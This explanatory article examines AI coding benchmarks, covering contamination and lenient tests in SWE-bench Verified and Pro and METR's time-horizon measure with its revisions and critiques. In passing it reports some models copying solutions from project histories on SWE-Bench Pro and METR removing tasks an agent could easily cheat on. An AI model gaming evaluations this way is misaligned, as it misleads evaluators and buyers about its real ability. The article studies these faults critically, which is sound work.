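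The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Lenient tests are especially easy to miss, since they produce no suspicious failures. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Software vendors disagree about how buyers should use SWE-Bench Pro scores. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) argues that every purchase based on Pro scores that year relied on defective data. Verdent recommends using the scores to sort models into broad tiers and ignoring small differences in rank. Sorting models this way seems reasonable when the gaps are large, provided that the models ran under the same conditions and did not look up the answers.

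The private tasks are better protected against contamination but not against bad tests. Scale AI used the same automated method to draw them from project histories, and OpenAI audited only the public set.

### Fresh tasks and tasks written from scratch

Jimenez and colleagues planned for contamination from the start. Their method can turn new pull requests into tasks with little human effort, so an evaluator can test a model on problems that developers solved after its training ended. But companies now train on very recent data, which makes this harder. When Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24, 2026, its knowledge ran up to May, so evaluators had about two months of uncontaminated material.

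Fresh tasks also need review. Without it, evaluators get tasks that models have not seen in training but whose tests have the same faults as the old ones. If evaluators applied the 2024 standards and again rejected 68% of candidates, they would have to examine about 315 tasks to get 100 good ones. Three reviewers per task would mean nearly 950 reviews, and evaluators would need a new set of tasks for the next generation of models.

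Scores on a replacement benchmark also can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. FrontierBench, which has 74 harder tasks, is the successor to the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. In Anthropic's tests with the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 18.7% on FrontierBench. Opus 5 scored 44.4% on FrontierBench, so the new benchmark again leaves room for improvement. Anthropic also ran several older models on FrontierBench so that their scores could be compared with Opus 5's.

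The most expensive remedy is to have developers write new problems, with tests designed to accept any correct solution. OpenAI favours this approach but did not name a replacement for Pro. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 long tasks that its developers wrote from scratch. FrontierCode also grades the quality of the code. In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, partly because some models had copied solutions from project histories. The Decoder reports that the change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

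The scores below, all reported by Anthropic, also depend on the choice of benchmark. Anthropic took the GPT-5.6 Sol figures from published results rather than from its own runs.

| Model | Verified | Pro (public) | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 80% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 64.6% | 72.7% |

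GPT-5.6 Sol ranks last on Pro and first on DeepSWE. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because DeepSWE has only 113 tasks and a score near 70% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The model's 15-point deficit on Pro is harder to attribute to chance. It could reflect Pro's faults, differences in how much the models already knew of its solutions, different scaffolds, or real differences in the models' strengths.

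Newly written tasks also need to be kept out of training data. OpenAI recommends putting benchmarks behind passwords and marking them with distinctive strings of text that developers can use to filter them out. The filtering only works if every developer does it.

### What a rising score on an old benchmark can still show

Large rises from a low starting point are still hard to explain by contamination alone. Most of the fixes in SWE-bench were already public when Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks in 2023. When Jimenez and colleagues told the models which files to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, so any exposure to the older fixes had helped it very little. Later models may remember more of the fixes, and better scaffolds have contributed a good deal, but a climb from 2% to about 80% almost certainly includes a large improvement in the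 models' ability to repair code.

A rise in scores is also more convincing when the same models improve on tasks they cannot have memorised. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, scores rose by 7 points on Verified, 10 on Pro and 10 on DeepSWE. Knowledge of old fixes would not help with problems written from scratch, so at least part of the gain is probably real. By contrast, the step from Fable 5 to Opus 5 amounts to five more tasks on Verified and slightly lower scores on the other two benchmarks, which is no useful evidence of which model is better.

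Low scores stay informative longest because contamination inflates scores. A model that still fails 40% of SWE-bench Verified, well beyond the share of flawed tasks, is not ready to repair software without help. A high score supports a narrower conclusion because the tasks are short. Reviewers estimated that a developer who knew what to do would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. An agent could score 91% without completing any of those 45.

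## Time horizon: measuring tasks by how long people take

Even a perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would not show how well an agent handles a job that takes a person a day or a week. To measure an agent's time horizon, METR tests it on tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than a day, then estimates the task length at which it fails about half the time. Because the result is a duration, it has no maximum, and METR can keep the same scale when models become too capable for its current tasks, provided that it finds longer ones. A model from 2019 and a model from 2026 can also appear on the same chart, whereas on an ordinary benchmark the older model would score close to zero or the newer one close to 100%.

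Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has since changed the set of tasks twice, and its estimates of how fast horizons grow have also changed, so a quoted growth rate means little without the version and the years it covers.

### The tasks

The original set had 170 tasks from three families:

- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one minute and 30 hours.
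- RE-Bench supplied seven difficult machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.
- Software Atomic Actions supplied 66 single steps from a developer's work, which take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023, which could do almost nothing longer.

The paper gives these examples:

| Task | Time a person needs |
|---|---|
| Choose the shell script from a list of four file names | 3 seconds |
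| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors | 8 hours |

A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which every fix exposes another fault, so whoever does the work has to remember what they have already tried. A program scores every task, which keeps people's opinions out of the result but limits the tasks to work a program can score.

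### Timing people

METR hired professionals in the three fields to attempt the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asked them to work as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

METR calculates the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. It multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. This gives one very slow attempt less influence than it would have on an ordinary average. If two people finish in one hour each and a third takes eight hours, the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes, while the geometric mean is two hours.

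The calculation excludes failed attempts. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks but only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench. METR had no human times to use for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

The people METR timed had never seen the code, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

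### Running the agents and fitting the curve

METR now runs each agent six times on every task, down from about eight in the original paper, and afterwards checks whether the token budget was large enough. Because METR runs the models itself, a company cannot improve its result by publishing only its best attempts.

METR then scores each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks are already pass-or-fail. Others give a graded score, for example when the aim is to make a program faster, and the agent passes if it reaches the target that METR set for the human participants. On RE-Bench, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

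Some tasks are variations on one another, and a large group of similar tasks could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore weighted each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its group, so a group of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

The last step fits a curve to the agent's results:

**success probability = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))**

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ gives 50%. Each doubling of *t* subtracts β from that expression, so β determines how quickly the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. METR knows *t* for each task and whether each run passed, and it finds the *h* and β that best match those results.

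Because the method uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from 10 hours to 20. Kwa and colleagues adapted the method from psychological testing, where researchers usually infer a question's difficulty from how many people answer it correctly. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. If that time were a poor predictor of difficulty for agents, the curve would fit poorly. In the original data, task length accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

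### A worked example

Take an agent with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the number that goes into σ is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 77%. The same calculation gives the agent's predicted success at other lengths:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
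| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

To find the 80% horizon, we solve the formula for task length. σ reaches 80% when its input is about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.31. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 doublings below its four-hour horizon, or about 48 minutes, which means it fails one in five tasks that take a person that long.

A β of 0.6 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. But β differs between agents, and one with the same four-hour 50% horizon and a β of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and 48 minutes, so a user could trust it with much larger jobs.

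On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (289 minutes against 173) but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes against 32). Opus succeeded more often on long tasks but was no more dependable on short ones. The 80% figure is more useful to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, though even that allows far more failures than most firms would accept. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

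### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

A four-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish sooner, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would revise it. METR does not report agents' running times because they vary so much with the setup and the company hosting the model.

METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind Anthropic's 30-hour claim, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours. The two figures are compatible because an agent can keep working on a job for 30 hours and still fail half of the tasks that would take a person two hours.

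An agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. At the time, it estimated the model's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can therefore fix some failures, but in many others the agent lacks something the task requires, and more attempts probably wouldn't help.

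The figure also applies only to the kinds of work in METR's tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### March 2025: doubling every seven months

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 and included in an updated version of the paper, reached about 110 minutes. METR later gave 94 minutes for o3 on the same set of tasks. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

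To get the interval, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random samples of their data, drawing first the groups of similar tasks, then the tasks and then the runs. Each model's horizon varied widely between samples, but the models' horizons tended to rise and fall together. If a sample happened to contain four-hour tasks that are easy for AI, every model looked better. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single point on it.

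The paper says the trend would matter even if all its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, such an error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by just under two years.

To see what had improved, the researchers also read the records of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from late 2024. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only two. o1 most often failed by giving up too early, which it did in 16 runs. The counts are not directly comparable, because o1 solved more of the tasks and its failures therefore came from harder ones. Still, an agent that notices a mistake and tries something else is less likely to need a person's help, so the drop in repeated actions is a reason to think that longer horizons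 reflect more autonomy.

Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, using its reviewers' time estimates. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One possible reason is that the estimates assume a developer who knows the project, and they may be too low, especially for easy tasks. If a task marked as ten minutes takes an outsider an hour, older models that could solve only such tasks get horizons that are too short, and later growth looks faster than it was. A time horizon therefore depends on how accurate the human times are, and figures from different benchmarks are not interchangeable.

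### January 2026: Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025 the best models could solve most of METR's tasks, and only 14 tasks took people eight hours or longer. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and changed the wording, the human time or both for another 53. It made most of the removals and changes because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily cheat. OpenAI found the same kinds of fault in SWE-bench. After correcting the faults in its own tasks, METR measured 14 of the models again.

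The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals for the new version.

| Model | Released | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 (170–729) |

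Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes the trend steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's in the first version and 61 times as long in version 1.1, although neither model had changed. Over the 29 months between the two models' releases, the first ratio implies doubling every 6.2 months and the second implies doubling every 4.9 months.

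For all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall and accepts that the quantity it measures has changed a little.

METR also moved to new software for running the tests, so it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old software, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Most of the change in the time horizons came from the new tasks and from chance.

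Adding more long tasks narrowed the uncertainty. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Good human timing, the method's main attraction, was therefore scarcest for the tasks that mattered most in measuring the newest models.

### Spring 2026: the models outgrow the tasks

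Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, less than three months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March it found a mistake in its analysis involving regularisation, a standard technique that stops a fitting procedure from choosing extreme curves when it has little data, and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Modelling choices like this affect the results more when models can complete most of the tasks, because the fitting procedure has fewer failures to use.

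Even the corrected figure came with a 95% interval from five to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy." Lee explains that the upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 failed too few tasks. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent can solve and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so its results ruled out a very short horizon but not a very long one.

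Twelve hours was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which was only two months older. Lee argues that with an interval this wide, nobody could know whether progress had accelerated or the estimate was a fluke. The shortage should affect the 80% horizon less, because that horizon falls at shorter lengths, where METR has more tasks and more human times. With a β of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours and 25 minutes.

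The result also exceeded expectations inside METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, one of its researchers recalls predicting, when Opus 4.5 still led at about five hours, that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. The researcher gave a 20% chance of it being under 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being over 40. Opus 4.6 was halfway to the 24-hour forecast by February.

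METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so the organisation needed to build longer ones. It did not have them ready in time for the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. On May 8, METR added an early version of that model to its chart with a horizon above 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The result is useful as a lower limit. The model was clearly better than anything METR had been able to measure precisely, but METR could not establish how much better with those tasks.

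METR's limited capacity also leaves gaps in the record. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 when it listed recent omissions. A model's absence from the chart is therefore not evidence that it did badly.

### November 2026: tasks of a week or more

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research itself. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set, TH2, includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which models did much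 worse.

Tasks of this length are hard to time. If METR asked three people to do a 40-hour task, it would need 120 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail. All 2,529 hours of human work behind the original paper would cover only 21 such tasks. Estimating the times takes much less work, but errors in the estimates can distort the trend. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true times, while its times for short tasks were right, the newest models' horizons would come out too long and the doubling time too short. If all the times were wrong by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change.

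*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure comes from reporting by The Information, which names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models. Both figures fit the earlier record fairly well. Task length rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later, which is three doublings, or one every four months. The five-hour and 40-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so close agreement would be partly luck.

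A one-week horizon at METR's usual 50% success rate would still mean that the model fails about half of week-long tasks. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, as they were in 2025, the model would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person about seven to ten hours, or roughly a day's work. A one-week horizon is also at the upper end of what the METR researcher had thought likely for the end of 2026.

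The original chart showed a doubling every seven months, not every four months as Newsroom America and Faisal both say. A rate near four months first appeared as METR's main estimate for recent models in version 1.1. Readers who take four months as the starting point would miss that METR's estimate of the pace has nearly doubled since March 2025.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

Small differences in doubling time make large differences over a year. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 3.3 hours in a year with a doubling time of seven months, and to about 10 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

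| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First version, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| First version, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The conversion from doubling time to yearly growth also magnifies the uncertainty. For version 1.1, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which means the time horizon grows between about 4.8 and almost 11 times a year. The rate since 2024 is the least certain because it is based on the fewest models and the shortest period. It implies 17-fold growth a year, which is faster than the rate METR reported in November.

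How long this pace can last is disputed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about version 1.1, put recent growth at about ten times a year and attributed it to companies' rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up too large a share of computing budgets to keep expanding as quickly. METR's November estimate does not show a slowdown yet.

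In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected models to reach a one-month horizon, which they counted as 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, models need about two doublings to reach 167 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would get there around mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in that range.

This calculation relies more on the doubling time than on any one horizon, and the doubling time has held up better than the horizons when outsiders reanalysed METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the human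 time by a given factor adds the same amount of difficulty for AI at every point on the scale.

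## Whether the time-horizon trend reflects real progress

Critics of METR's chart dispute different claims. Some doubt the level, such as METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do half of the software tasks that take a person about five hours. Others doubt the direction, or whether rising horizons reflect real progress at all. There is also a dispute about the pace, because METR first reported that horizons doubled every seven months and now reports that they double about every four. An objection can refute one of these claims without affecting the others. For example, if METR's figures for how long tasks take people were all double the true times, the levels would be wrong but the direction and pace would stay the same.

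### Too few long tasks

METR agrees that the time horizons it reports are imprecise. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, admits having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Kwa also sees little point in asking whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the previous best.

In March 2026 Alexander Barry, also of METR, tested how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. The selection of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, and can often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Barry focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choices in the analysis.

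| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only the tasks METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, giving the model extra successes on short tasks lowers its 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon.

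A separate correction deals with errors in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. To estimate the effect on the horizon, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

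All the alternatives in the table fall within METR's published interval of five to 66 hours, but they are also all below the main estimate of 12 hours, which suggests that it was too high. A lower estimate also means slower growth, because errors in the human times made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. An increase from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026 implies a doubling about every three and a half months. With the corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is about five and a half months.

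### The people METR timed

METR recruited most of the people it timed from its employees' professional networks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), calls this a biased sample and objects that about three successful attempts per task cannot represent software engineers in general. Kwa accepts that a different group would give different times, and expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster.

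Witkin also argues that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly, but the incentives seem to have favoured speed, at least for people who thought they could win. On top of $50 to $100 an hour, people got one bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest. On a task that took people four hours on average, someone on $100 an hour would earn $200 for succeeding and a further $400 for beating everyone else. An extra hour of slow work would bring in only $100.

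Unfamiliarity with the code probably matters more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers METR timed. A model with a five-hour horizon by METR's measure might then replace only half an hour of that expert's work.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone works on a task for five hours and gives up, the task would have taken that person more than five hours. METR ignores such attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. Kwa acknowledges that counting them would increase the estimated task lengths and so raise the horizons.

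On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that measured several of these effects. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to between 410 and 470. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than usual by as much as its participants typically differed from one another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The true figure for Opus 4.5 could be from 2 hours 19 minutes to more than 12 hours.

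None of this changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The evidence that horizons are growing at all is even stronger. Measured horizons grew 91-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. If GPT-4's figure were too low by a factor of 2.3 and Opus 4.5's too high by the same factor, horizons would still have grown 17-fold.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that has not been tested. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and METR is underestimating how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

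### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Better timing would not answer the objection that Marcus and Davis raise in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They praise the care that went into METR's tasks but consider the vertical axis arbitrary. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on the passage's length. They argue that one could assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both. They are right that a horizon depends on the tasks, but this is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR gives old and new models the same tasks.

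The exponential growth also depends on the choice of scale. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), Shashwat Goel recovered the same trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the task lengths. A reader of the post pointed out that Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of the tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. On METR's chart, those small differences make Opus 4.5's horizon roughly two times as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's.

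A METR researcher replied that fitting other curves gives the same exponential trend, so METR's choice of curve does not cause it. The trend appears because METR's tasks span many doublings of the time humans need to complete them, and models' raw scores rise at a fairly steady rate. Whether progress has really been exponential therefore depends on whether each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

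Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line as human time doubles. They let the data determine the shape instead:

**success probability = σ(α − β × f(log₂ t))**

As before, *t* is the time a person needs and σ turns a number into a probability. Each model has its own ability, α, while β and *f* are the same for all models. *f* converts human time into difficulty using a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces joined end to end. The researchers let the curve bend but not fall, so a longer task can never count as easier on average.

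Their fuller version adds item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. If two tasks each take a person ten minutes but most models pass one and fail the other, the method can rate the second as harder. It gives each task its own difficulty, made up of three parts: the value the spline predicts from human time, an adjustment shared by similar tasks, and an adjustment for that task alone. A model's horizon is the human time at which its success rate averages 50% across this spread of difficulties.

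The researchers also allowed for repeated runs tending to agree. A model's attempts at a task all pass or all fail 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Running a model six times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of six tasks.

Difficulty barely rose with length for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, and stayed close to METR's straight line for shorter and longer tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

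Nguyen and Fithian checked that the new curve was better and not just more flexible by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. The new curve beat a straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the most capable models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

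The researchers then plotted each model's ability, α, instead of its horizon. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's straight line uses results from every task, so it averages out the flat stretch. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute its exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches. METR's week-long tasks are well outside the range they checked.

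### Training for the test

Goel's main objection is that the result depended on few tasks. During 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. The topics of these tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A company could commission similar exercises and train on them, which would raise its models' measured horizon without making them better at other work. Companies have commercial reasons to train on such tasks anyway, and Goel does not accuse any of them of doing it to raise their measured horizon.

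Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a few tasks can affect a model's estimated time horizon. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four, and METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity tasks, and Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity.

Contamination is a related worry. Witkin calculates that about a third of the task families in METR's main collection have solutions publicly available online. Barry found that METR has published descriptions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks. Excluding them moved most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%.

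Opus 4.6 was the exception, falling by 40%. Nearly all of the drop came from machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so Barry suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

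METR cannot fully solve the problem of companies training models on work similar to its test tasks. Kwa points out that companies can use any automatically scored task as training material. To avoid overestimating what models can do in practice, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard for a small nonprofit. Unlike memorising answers, though, practising thousands of programming exercises does make a model better at programming. The time horizon therefore measures real progress in the kinds of work that companies train for, but probably overstates progress elsewhere.

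### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin quotes a list of differences from the original paper by Kwa and colleagues: the tasks are scored automatically, there are no other agents to work with or compete against, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and little changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task that took a person at least a minute. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result.

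This is a convincing objection to the level of the published horizon. A company whose work resembles the messier tasks should expect much less from agents than the horizon implies. It is a weaker objection to the direction of the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. But even the messier half consists of tasks that a program can score, so it cannot represent work that requires taste or judgement.

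METR tested some work of that kind in its November 2026 update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Without comparable scores from older models, we can't tell from these results whether judgement is improving slowly, quickly or not at all.

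Kwa mentions another awkward result, from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the time it takes, yet it did not predict whether models succeeded, and Kwa does not know why. Naam used records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, and estimates that 80% time horizons on that work are less than one-thirtieth as long as extrapolations from METR's benchmark suggest.

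### Success half the time

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, some commentators said the model had broken the benchmark. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), replied that it had done so only at a 50% success rate, and that METR's tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. Naam puts the model's time horizon at four hours for 80% success and more than 16 hours for 50%.

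METR agrees that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can safely hand over tasks of that length. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work that AI can take over. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. METR calculates it from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Researchers also disagree about the direction of the error. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, while Barry found that reasonable alternative curves could give horizons up to twice as long as METR's.

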